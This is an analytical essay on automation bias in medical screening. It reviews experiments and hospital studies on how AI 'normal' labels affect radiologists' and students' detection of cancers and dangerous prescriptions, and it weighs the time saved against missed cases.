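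So people spend less effort after an explicit low-risk label, and how much less depends partly on mistakes unrelated to that label. Hospital software that often flags healthy scans might make radiologists check the scans it tags "normal" more carefully, but they would probably also take its warnings less seriously.

The students were not too trusting overall, since every group would have done better by always going along with the boxes. The images were hard to read, and the boxes were usually right. A person who checks a label can also overrule it when it is correct, so extra care is worthwhile only if the person can catch enough of the label's mistakes to make up for these errors.

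### When people think an AI is helping them

In the gauge experiments, people relied on a real automated system. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland and two German universities tested whether merely believing that an AI is helping can have a similar effect. They had 27 people play the Columbia Card Task, a game in which players win or lose points by turning over cards with hidden values, and led them to believe that an AI was improving their mental abilities as they played. The AI was a sham and gave them no real help.

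Most players thought the AI had improved their performance, and those who expected a lot from it took more risks. As in Gamble and Walker's bicycle helmet experiment, people seemed to respond to feeling better equipped, even though they had no extra protection.

This is weak evidence about low-risk labels. Twenty-seven people is a small sample, and optimists may both expect more from AI and gamble more, whatever the experimenters tell them. The players also risked only points. Most importantly, the sham AI was supposed to make players sharper, and it did not mark any card as safe. A radiologist who thinks software has made them better at reading scans might take more chances with every scan, including those without a low-risk label.

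### Giving up on "I don't know"

Another way to measure care is to see whether people admit they don't have enough information. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to an AI system, which the researchers had chosen because it nearly always got these questions wrong.

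In the first four experiments, people could ask the AI for an answer, and in the fifth, its answer appeared automatically. In three experiments, half the participants won 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They neither won nor lost money if they declined to answer. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
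|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: stored AI answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: with reminders of the payments | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The effect is large and appears in every experiment. When no money was involved, people with the AI answered more questions but got only 9.2% right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. So besides guessing at questions they would otherwise have left unanswered, some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. In experiment 2, when no money was involved, confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it.

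Money helped a little. In experiment 3, it reduced the number of times people asked the AI from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six and raised their share of right answers from 11% to 16%. With money, both they and people without the AI declined more often, and the gap between the two groups was about as wide (33 percentage points) as it was without money (30 points).

With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. When money was at stake in experiment 3, people with the AI got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 36 cents over six questions. Those without the AI lost about 3 cents. The AI increased its users' losses, which they could have avoided by leaving every question blank.

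Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was usually wrong. That doesn't quite follow, since whether trusting an adviser is sensible depends on what people have reason to believe, and the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the same questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, the models were frequently right on all but the hardest one, so someone used to such systems would have had good reason to expect a correct answer. Participants in experiment 2 were too confident, but given the confidence they reported, answering was also the right choice financially.

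The experiments are therefore better evidence of misplaced trust than of laziness. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether an AI that is usually correct, as most deployed systems are, reduces declining by as much. They also did not record whether people looked for the answer elsewhere, so nobody knows how much effort people put into accepting or overriding the AI's answer.

Shaw and Nave (2026), whose experiments Marcoccia and colleagues summarise, found a similar effect. They secretly varied how accurate an AI was, and people who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. A ten-cent reward for right answers did not remove the effect. Larger rewards might do more, but a person who already feels sure of an answer has little reason to check it, however large the reward.

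## Experiments in which a medical "normal" result was wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues misled people with wrong AI answers about films they knew little about. Radiologists are experts on X-rays, so they might be harder to mislead. Several research teams have tested this by giving doctors or medical students a wrong "normal" result and comparing their decisions with those made on the same cases without it.

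### Four cancers labelled "normal"

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists looked at one chest X-ray from each of 90 patients, half of whom had lung cancer, and decided which patients needed a follow-up CT scan. They read the same X-rays in four sessions, on average almost four months apart.

The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and the experimenter read it aloud. The radiologists believed these results came from AI programs, but a researcher had chosen them all. The sham results were correct for 78 patients, but labeled 4 cancers normal and 8 healthy patients abnormal. The experimenter said that the AI's results from one of these sessions would not be saved and that those from the other two would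 be. In the last session, a box also outlined the suspicious area whenever the result was "Abnormal".

| Session | Missed, among the 4 cancers called normal | Sent for a CT scan, among the 8 healthy patients called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result saved, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result saved, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

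Radiologists who found nearly all of these four cancers on their own missed between a fifth and a third of them after a false "normal". The effect is clear, but its size is uncertain because there were so few readings. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story, which left five readers and four cancers, or 20 readings per session. The percentages come from a statistical model and correspond to at most one miss without AI and about four to seven with it. The 95% range for the 33.0% figure runs from 21.5% to 46.9%.

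The session without AI always came first. Seeing the same X-rays again should, if anything, have made the radiologists better at reading them, so the order probably doesn't explain the extra misses. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice might explain why they missed fewer cancers there than in the other session with saved results. Bernstein and colleagues suggest instead that the boxes saved effort on "abnormal" images and left the radiologists more attention for the "normal" ones, but this is a guess, since they did not measure effort or reading time.

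Deleting the results made less difference. Missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 26.7%, which could be due to chance, and false alarms fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, a small but statistically significant drop. Bernstein and colleagues think doctors are reluctant to contradict an AI system on the record because a lawyer might later find the disagreement. Nobody could sue over these sham results, so the experiment can't measure how strong that fear would be in a hospital.

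### Cancers that older software left unmarked

Doctors had used software to read mammograms long before this, and an early British experiment found a similar effect by accident. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined how often readers make a mistake when the software does. The software marked suspicious areas, about two per case on average, so an unmarked mammogram was a form of low-risk label.

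Twenty readers looked at 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, with the software's marks. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place in 11 and left 9 unmarked. The readers recalled so few of the patients with cancer that Alberdi and colleagues suspected the cases were unusually hard. They then asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the software.

| Share of correct decisions | With the software | Without it |
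|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers left unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

Hard cases partly explain the low figures. Six experienced readers re-examined the cancers, and Alberdi and colleagues concluded from their judgements that six of the tumours were probably invisible on the mammogram. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it, but this comparison is based on only about five cancers.

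Readers were not randomly assigned to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Readers with the software recalled fewer patients of every kind, including those whose cancers it had marked correctly. If that 9-point gap reflects a general difference between the groups, the missing marks explain about 16 of the 25 points. This correction is crude, because the 9-point gap could be due to chance, but it suggests that the often-quoted 21% and 46% overstate the effect somewhat.

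Readers didn't seem to notice how poor the software was in this test. All of them had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of cancers, compared with two-thirds here. Of the ten readers who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five thought its marks were more useful because there were fewer distracting ones.

### Not looking, or looking and dismissing

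Alberdi and colleagues thought that when the software failed to mark a cancer, some radiologists probably missed it because they ended their search early, while others probably saw a faint shadow but decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. The software's makers had intended it only to point out areas that radiologists might overlook, but radiologists may have used the absence of a mark as a second opinion on what they had already found.

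In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to study ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a modern commercial AI system. The researchers had picked many cases that the system got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed. The readers' median detection rate for those 14 cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This fall was larger than in the chest X-ray experiment, and the system's mistakes were real.

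According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), readers searched the images differently only when the AI was wrong. They couldn't have known when it was wrong, so having the AI on doesn't seem to have made them less careful overall. They also apparently searched no differently when the AI flagged nothing on healthy cases, although there were only six such cases.

The fixed order matters more here than in the chest X-ray experiment, because readers also became more willing to say that nothing was wrong on the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked. Their median share of correct decisions on those cases rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one harmless area that six of the ten readers marked without AI and only two marked with it. The AI marked that area but gave it a suspicion score of 10 out of 100, which may have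 reassured readers. But readers may also have been less willing to mark anything as suspicious in the second round for some other reason, which would explain part of the fall from 71% to 39%.

Laboratory experiments in which people search for rare cancers give some support to the idea that people see a cancer but dismiss it as harmless. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people more often mistook a cancer for a benign mass when the computer's cue was wrong. The same laboratory found this in some of its other experiments but not all. If doctors dismiss cancers they have already seen, making them look longer would not fix the problem.

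### Experience and skill

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from a sham AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings, correct suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
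|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group, whose members had worked as radiologists for more than 15 years on average, misread most of the wrongly labelled cases, according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*.

These falls do not measure the effect of a false all-clear, because some of the wrong suggestions were too high rather than too low, and inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the ones that were too high. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so the study doesn't show how they would have rated the same 12 mammograms alone. If those 12 were harder than the other 28, the table overstates the effect.

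When software misses a cancer, it may impair very skilled readers more than others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the earlier British trial, in which 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without the software. On average, the software had made no detectable difference. But with it, the 44 weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (about 32 more detections in 1,980 readings), while the 6 best readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones (about 13 fewer in 90). The software had correctly marked most of the easier cancers but missed most of the harder ones.

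This makes sense if the best readers would have found many of the hard cancers on their own, while others would have missed them anyway. It doesn't contradict Dratsch and colleagues, because years of experience and skill are different things. The finding is tentative, though, because Povyakalo and colleagues chose the groups after looking at the data and picked the best readers by their results without the software. Some of those readers had presumably been lucky and would have done worse the second time in any case, although Povyakalo and colleagues think this mattered little.

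Doctors often overrule AI that has missed something. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, most of the radiologists correctly contradicted the AI in 76 instances, including 52 in which it had missed a fracture. That count leaves out fractures that most radiologists missed along with the AI, so it can't measure how often the AI misled radiologists.

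### Medicines without a warning

In an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students missed more dangerous prescriptions when their alert system wrongly stayed silent than when they had no alert system. A heavy workload doesn't seem to explain this. When the system wrongly stayed silent, students missed 79.2% of the dangerous medicines in cases with three medicines to prescribe and 75.0% in cases with eight. In some cases, the experimenters also interrupted students with a dose calculation, and this made no clear difference either.

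Complacency in the gauge-watching experiments disappeared when people had only one task, but these students showed it even though prescribing was their only task. One possible reason, which Lyell and colleagues also raise, is that checking took more effort. Checking a gauge takes a glance, whereas a student has to look up each medicine and compare it with the patient's history.

The interruptions appeared only when a student opened the drug reference, so they also showed who checked. Without an alert system, 84 of 120 students opened it, compared with 116 of 120 when the system was wrong. Most of those 116 probably did so to look into one of the system's false alarms. Many still didn't catch the dangerous medicine, even with the right source open.

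### Expecting few cancers

People who expect to find few cancers tend to find fewer, with or without software labels. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms of 758 Swedish women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. The original radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Three other radiologists then read the set without AI, and later read it again with a commercial AI system. They did not know the proportion of cancers but presumably realised that it was high.

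| | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 159 |
| Test set without AI | 81% | 67% | 148 |
| Test set with AI | 75% | 86% | 161 |

The original radiologists had more information about each woman, and the other three knew that a recall would not frighten a real patient, so expectation may not be the only reason for the rise from 61% to 81%. But the other three caught more cancers and raised far more false alarms, as one would expect from people who think that cancer is common.

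With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had caught before and caught 16 they had missed. The wrong labels did harm among women with cancer, but the radiologists also cleared many more healthy women and, as the last column shows, became better overall at telling women with and without cancer apart. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had set the AI's threshold to suit ordinary screening, and they think it moved readers back towards their normal way of working. Experiments with many cancers may therefore exaggerate the harm from a false "normal", because readers without AI are unusually alert in them.

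A lower expectation of cancer can't explain all of the harm. In the chest X-ray experiment, the share of cancers was the same in every session. Radiologists flagged fewer of the cancers that the AI labeled normal but more of the healthy patients it labeled abnormal. If they had simply come to expect fewer cancers, they would have flagged fewer of both. Lower expectations could more easily explain Alberdi and colleagues' results, since the group with the software recalled fewer patients of every kind.

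A "normal" label is also a reason to expect no cancer in that image. The sham AI in the chest X-ray experiment called 41 patients normal, and 4 of them had cancer. A radiologist who knew this would have been right to lower the chance of cancer from 50% to about 10% before looking at the image. But these four images contained enough evidence for radiologists to find nearly all of the cancers without AI, and a "normal" label that was wrong about 10% of the time was a poor reason to discount that evidence.

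An earlier British experiment by Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, used a more realistic mix of cases. It drew on 10,096 mammograms, 315 of them from women with cancer. During training, the researchers lowered the share of cancers in the practice sets from 25% to 5% so that readers would get used to dismissing marks. Readers examined each mammogram before seeing the software's marks. They recalled 58% of the women with cancer whose mammograms had at least one mark, but only 7% of those whose mammograms had none.

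The large gap probably has little to do with carelessness. The original screening had found only 85 of the 315 cancers, and doctors diagnosed many of the others years later, so there may often have been nothing to see. Gilbert and colleagues argue that missing marks did not mislead the readers, because the readers recalled 29 women whose cancers the software had not marked. Their conclusion is too strong, because readers who find some unmarked cancers may still miss others that they would have found without the software.

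### Wrong advice from language models

Recent experiments have tested whether doctors also follow mistakes by language models, which give advice in fluent sentences instead of marks or scores. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The physicians could consult a model's suggestions on six written cases, but for one group the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions on three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course helped, only that it did not prevent the harm. The errors were also not specifically false all-clears.

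Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from what they believed was either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases. Some automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice. If so, a hospital that replaced the software with a second doctor who made the same mistakes might have much the same problem.

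Another experiment from 2026, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave trainee doctors breast images with a model's risk estimates, some of them deliberately wrong. It counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the model's mistake. This method can overcount automation bias because it includes trainees who would have made the same mistake alone.

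### Rare mistakes and common gains

These experiments can't show how often "normal" results are wrong in clinical practice, because the researchers chose how many wrong ones to include. In the chest X-ray experiment, about 1 in 10 "normal" results was wrong. If the sham AI had the same error rates in a group where 6 in 1,000 people had cancer, about 1 in 1,500 "normal" results would be wrong.

People might respond differently to such rare mistakes. Radiologists who almost never see a wrong "normal" may trust the label even more, as drivers in the Munich simulator did with the car that never asked for help. But having real patients, and often earlier images to compare, could also make them more careful. Hospital trials are more realistic, but *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out that they can't count the misses directly.

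Whether correct labels help more than wrong ones harm depends partly on how well people do without them. Lyell and colleagues' students missed about half of the dangerous prescriptions without alerts, which left correct alerts a lot of room to help. Correct alerts cut misses by 40.8 percentage points, while misses rose by 28.7 points when the system failed to flag a dangerous prescription. On those figures, an alert system would reduce misses overall if it flagged more than about 41% of the dangerous prescriptions. This assumes that students would respond the same way to a better or worse system, and it ignores the safe medicines they withheld after false alarms.

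The same calculation for the chest X-rays gives a closer result. When the results were saved and there were no boxes, each radiologist missed about 1.2 more of the four wrongly cleared cancers than without AI. The sham AI was right about the other 41 cancers, so catching 3 percentage points more of those would have made up for the loss. Bernstein and colleagues report that the radiologists did better when the AI was right, so it may have helped them find more cancers in total.

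In the eye-tracking experiment, the breast-screening readers' detection rate fell by 32 percentage points on the cancers that the AI missed. In a hospital where the AI missed 10% of cancers, a drop of that size would lower the overall detection rate by 3.2 points. To make up for it, readers would need to raise their detection rate on the other 90% by about 3.6 points. That seems achievable, and RSNA (2025) reports that radiologists in another eye-tracking experiment detected breast cancer more accurately with AI than without it.

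Sánchez notes that the evidence for the benefits of AI in diagnosis comes from large trials, while the evidence for harm comes mostly from small experiments. Researchers usually plan trials to detect benefits, so a shortage of large trials showing harm is only weak evidence that the harm is small.

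## What happened when hospitals used "normal" tags

Hospital records show how well radiologists perform with real patients, when wrong "normal" results are rare. These records are harder to interpret than experiments because radiologists often choose when to use the software and a missed cancer can take years to appear.

### Older software in American hospitals

American radiologists were the first to use such software on a large scale. Like the software in the early British experiments, it marked suspicious spots on mammograms. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* (Watanabe, Lim and colleagues, 2019) reports that radiologists used it for more than 70% of American screening mammograms. The paper also summarises a 2015 comparison by Lehman and colleagues, which covered 271 radiologists, 66 facilities and more than 300,000 patients.

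Radiologists caught fewer cancers with the software than without it, and called back more women unnecessarily. The odds of catching a cancer were 0.53 times as high with the software. A radiologist who catches 80% of cancers alone would catch about 68% with it, although the 95% range runs from 54% to just under 80%.

Nobody had assigned the software at random, so these radiologists may have differed in other ways when they worked without it. The comparison also doesn't show whether they trusted unmarked scans too much or got tired from dismissing false marks. Watanabe and colleagues also received money from CureMetrix, which was developing a replacement for the older software and stood to benefit from evidence of its failings.

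### Two functions in the German software

PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, examined the use of newer software in ordinary screening at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either found it suspicious, they discussed it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

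The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, shows radiologists a "normal" tag on some of the scans they open in its viewer. It also has an alert for the most suspicious 1.5% or so of scans, which appears only if the radiologist has already judged the scan unsuspicious. The alert outlines the worrying area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. The remaining scans, about two in five, get neither.

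Eisemann and colleagues counted a scan in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report from Vara's viewer. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in that group and 5.7 in the other, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, but this difference could be due to chance.

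Those figures are for both functions together, so the tag could be doing harm that the alert's benefits outweigh. The alert does seem to have helped. In the AI group, 3,959 scans were suspicious enough to trigger it, and radiologists saw it for the 2,233 they had dismissed. They changed their minds about 1,077 of these, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That probably overstates the alert's benefit a little, because the second reader might have caught some of them.

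Radiologists also rejected more than half of the alerts they saw, so they did not always do what the software suggested. Some of the women whose alerts they rejected may have had cancer too.

### Sixteen seconds

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans, 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds on scans with an alert. Some scans took very long, which raised the averages to 39 seconds for tagged scans and 67 seconds for all the others.

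The difference between 16 and 30 seconds does not necessarily mean that radiologists took less care. The software tags a scan when it detects almost nothing suspicious, and a radiologist would probably read such a scan quickly anyway, because there is nothing to enlarge or compare with older images. Alerts take longer partly because the radiologist has to decide twice. Putting tagged scans in a separate list may also save time without reducing attention.

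Eisemann and colleagues could measure reading times only in Vara's viewer, so they had none for such scans without the tag. The tag probably accounts for at most 14 of the 30 seconds, and possibly for none.

### Cancers among the tagged scans

The software scored every mammogram in the study, including those that both radiologists read in another viewer. We can therefore compare what radiologists found with and without its support among all the scans it classified as normal. The counts below are from Eisemann and colleagues, and the rates are calculated from them.

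| Scans the software classified as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Woman recalled | 1,905 (1.23%) | 1,162 (1.08%) |
| Biopsy before any surgery | 82 (53 per 100,000) | 86 (80 per 100,000) |
| Cancer found | 20 (13 per 100,000) | 25 (23 per 100,000) |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among these scans instead of 20. If the tag caused the whole gap, it led them to miss about 16 cancers and lowered their detection rate by about 45%. The eye-tracking experiment with British readers found a similar fall, though the match may well be a coincidence.

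Sixteen is small compared with the 204 cancers found through alerts. If those 204 are the benefit to expect from the software, the tag would have offset about 8% of that benefit.

However, there is good reason to doubt that the tag caused the gap, because the counts are tiny. If the tag had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in 16, and the 95% range for the number of lost cancers is roughly zero to 33.

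The radiologists also chose which viewer to use for each scan, sometimes after seeing the tag. Some read all the tagged scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same viewer. For much of the study, Vara's viewer couldn't enlarge all four images of a woman's breasts at once. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged scan therefore had a reason to finish reading it in other software, which could put that scan in the control group. If this happened with only seven of the 25 cancers in the control group, that would account for the whole gap.

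In their main analysis, Eisemann and colleagues accounted for these choices by comparing, as far as possible, scans that had the same pair of readers and the same software classification. The raw counts in the table are not adjusted for who read the scans.

Other features of the study would hide an effect of the tag. In 59% of the AI group's scans, only one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer, so the other read the scan without a tag and could catch what the first missed. In a hospital where both readers see the tag, any drop in detection could be larger. Eisemann and colleagues also point out that radiologists were still learning to use the software and might behave differently later, as some drivers in the Volvo trial did.

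### Did the tag reduce recalls?

Eisemann and colleagues write that labelling scans as normal "may exploit automation bias", people's readiness to go along with the software, and so help to reduce the recall rate, because radiologists may be less likely to recall a healthy woman by mistake. That would be a benefit, since 1,885 of the 1,905 women in the AI group whom radiologists recalled despite the tag turned out not to have cancer. But a radiologist who becomes less willing to recall women with tagged scans will also send home some of the few who do have cancer.

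Radiologists in the AI group recalled more of the women with tagged scans than the control group did (1.23% against 1.08%), so the raw figures don't show such a reduction. But the AI group also recalled more women overall. Among women with untagged scans, excluding recalls that followed an alert, it recalled 8.7%, compared with 7.0% in the control group. The AI group therefore recalled about 24% more women than the control group when there was no tag, but only 13% more when there was one. This is consistent with the tag making radiologists somewhat less ready to recall women, but differences between the sites or the women could produce the same pattern.

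### What the tag buys

The software as a whole was probably worth having, since 204 extra cancers were found and 16 were missed. That doesn't show that the tag was worth having, because a hospital could switch it off and keep the alerts. The case for the tag depends on how much time it saves.

Radiologists read roughly 219,000 tagged scans in Vara's viewer, if tagged scans made up the same share of readings there as in the AI group overall. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged scan and 67 seconds on each of the others. If tagged scans would also have taken 67 seconds without the tag, it saved about 1,700 hours. The true figure is probably much lower, because tagged scans are easier. If the tag did lead radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the hospitals gained at most about 100 hours of a radiologist's time for each missed cancer, which is a poor exchange unless the radiologists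 used that time to find cancers elsewhere.

The time saved by the tag may have helped radiologists find more cancers in the other scans. Among scans without the tag, radiologists in the AI group found cancer in 1.37%, even leaving out the cancers found through alerts, compared with 1.25% in the control group. That is nearly 130 more cancers than they would have found at the control group's rate. Some of this must come from differences between the groups, since dense breast tissue, which is associated with a higher risk of cancer, was more common in the AI group (36.4% of women against 31.4%). But the estimate that the tag led radiologists to miss 16 cancers comes from the same unadjusted counts, so anyone who accepts it has little reason to dismiss the possibility that the time saved helped them find many more.

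### The missing follow-up

All these figures count only cancers found soon after screening. Eisemann and colleagues followed women for at least 200 days, long enough to complete the diagnosis of those the radiologists had recalled. A woman whose cancer both radiologists missed would usually be counted as healthy.

There were probably many such women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme caught only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even with two readers. If the programme did about as well during PRAIM, when radiologists found 2,881 cancers, roughly 1,200 more came to light later. If the software had tagged even a tenth of those women's scans "normal", that would add 120 cancers to the 45 in the table.

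Follow-up could also show whether the tag caused the gap of 16. If it made radiologists miss those cancers, more women with tagged scans should have developed symptoms in the AI group than in the control group. There would be no such excess if the gap arose only because the two groups contained different women.

Eisemann and colleagues planned to look for later cancers two to three years after screening. The three-year point for the last women screened was February 2026. The University of Lübeck's project page lists PRAIM as completed in April 2025. It lists the original paper as the only publication and gives no results on later cancers.

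### One reader instead of two

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a Swedish trial that deliberately assigned fewer radiologists to scans an AI system had labelled low-risk. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to an AI group or a control group. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read nearly every scan without AI.

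Radiologists could see the score before and while they read the scan, so a low score could make the first reader less careful as well as remove the second. Several rules limited the danger. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone. The software outlined suspicious areas on scans with scores of 8 or more, but radiologists were to turn on the outlines only after reading the scan without them. For the 1% of scans with the highest risk, they were to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

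Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to determine which group's scans they would read, so they couldn't choose their cases as the radiologists in Germany had.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the readings and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The interval cancer counts below are calculated from that paper's rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

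| | With AI, mostly one reader | Without AI, two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and cleared just as many healthy women. This result is the strongest evidence so far that an organisation can use a low-risk label to cut back on care and still do better overall.

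The catch rates make the AI look slightly better than it is. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, but the total found at screening or in the following two years was 420 with AI and 355 without. Most of the 76 extra finds must therefore correspond to cancers still undiscovered in the control group. Some of those would turn up at the next screening, and others might never have caused any harm. Of the extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. About half of those were the most aggressive grade, though, and there was no increase in the mildest.

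Interval cancers are a better guide to harm from missed cases. There were about 12% fewer with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more in exchange for the lighter workload, and the upper end of the interval is just within that limit.

Removing so many second readings did little damage, probably because second readers find few extra cancers and the Swedish hospital kept them for the highest-scoring tenth of scans. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or about 23 in a group of this size. They also cite earlier studies of the same software, in which the highest-scoring tenth contained 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening and 45% of the interval cancers. If the cancers that only a second reader finds are spread across the scores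 like other cancers found at screening, dropping the second reader for the remaining scans would lose about 3 of the 23. If they are more like interval cancers, which are harder to see, the loss would be about 13. Either loss is much smaller than the gain of 76.

The trial doesn't show whether radiologists took less care when they saw a low score. Testing that would require comparing one radiologist who saw the score with one who didn't, but the trial compared two complete ways of working. Some radiologists might have read low-scoring scans less carefully and missed a few cancers, while the software helped them find many more among the high-scoring ones. They might also have taken more care than usual because they knew nobody else would read the scan.

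The number of readings fell by 44%, but the time radiologists spent reading may have fallen by less, because the readings that were dropped were all of lower-scoring scans, which probably take less time.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a similar improvement in Denmark's screening programme. With AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the reading workload fell by a third. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes in the programme could have contributed.

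### When nobody reads the scan

A hospital can go further and drop the first reader too. In September 2026, Vara received European certification for a version of its software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, says that at least one radiologist must still read all remaining scans, and that the certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms. Constantin adds that PRAIM did not test this use, because its radiologists read the tagged scans.

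The nearest thing to a test is a calculation by Eisemann and colleagues, who used the PRAIM data but assumed that nobody in the AI group had read the tagged scans. This removes the 20 cancers found in those scans and the 1,905 recalls that came from them. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with the actual 17.6%, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower.

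On these figures, reading the tagged scans achieved very little. Radiologists recalled about 95 women for each cancer they found in the tagged scans, compared with about 6 in the other scans. If both readers spent 39 seconds on each tagged scan, they spent about 170 hours reading for each cancer found. That excludes the time spent in more than 8,000 consensus conferences.

But radiologists found those 20 cancers in scans they knew were tagged "normal". If the tag made them less careful, it partly caused the low yield, and using that yield as evidence that the scans need no reader would be circular. The control group's rate gives a more cautious estimate of about 36 cancers lost if the scans were skipped. That is only around 2% of the cancers found in the AI group, and a programme might reasonably accept the loss if radiologists used the time saved to find more cancers elsewhere. The estimate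 leaves out cancers that both readers missed, but skipping the scans would not add to those.

When radiologists stop reading the scans tagged as normal, they lose one way of noticing when the software goes wrong. Vara relies on a monitoring system called ATMON, which tracks each site's equipment, daily performance, cancer detection and recall rates, and returns the site to full reading by radiologists if any of these moves outside set limits. ATMON could probably detect a new X-ray machine that distorted the scores, or a sudden jump in the share of scans classified as normal. A fault that affected only certain tumours would be harder to spot. Cancers in the unread scans will come to light only when the women develop symptoms or attend a later screening.

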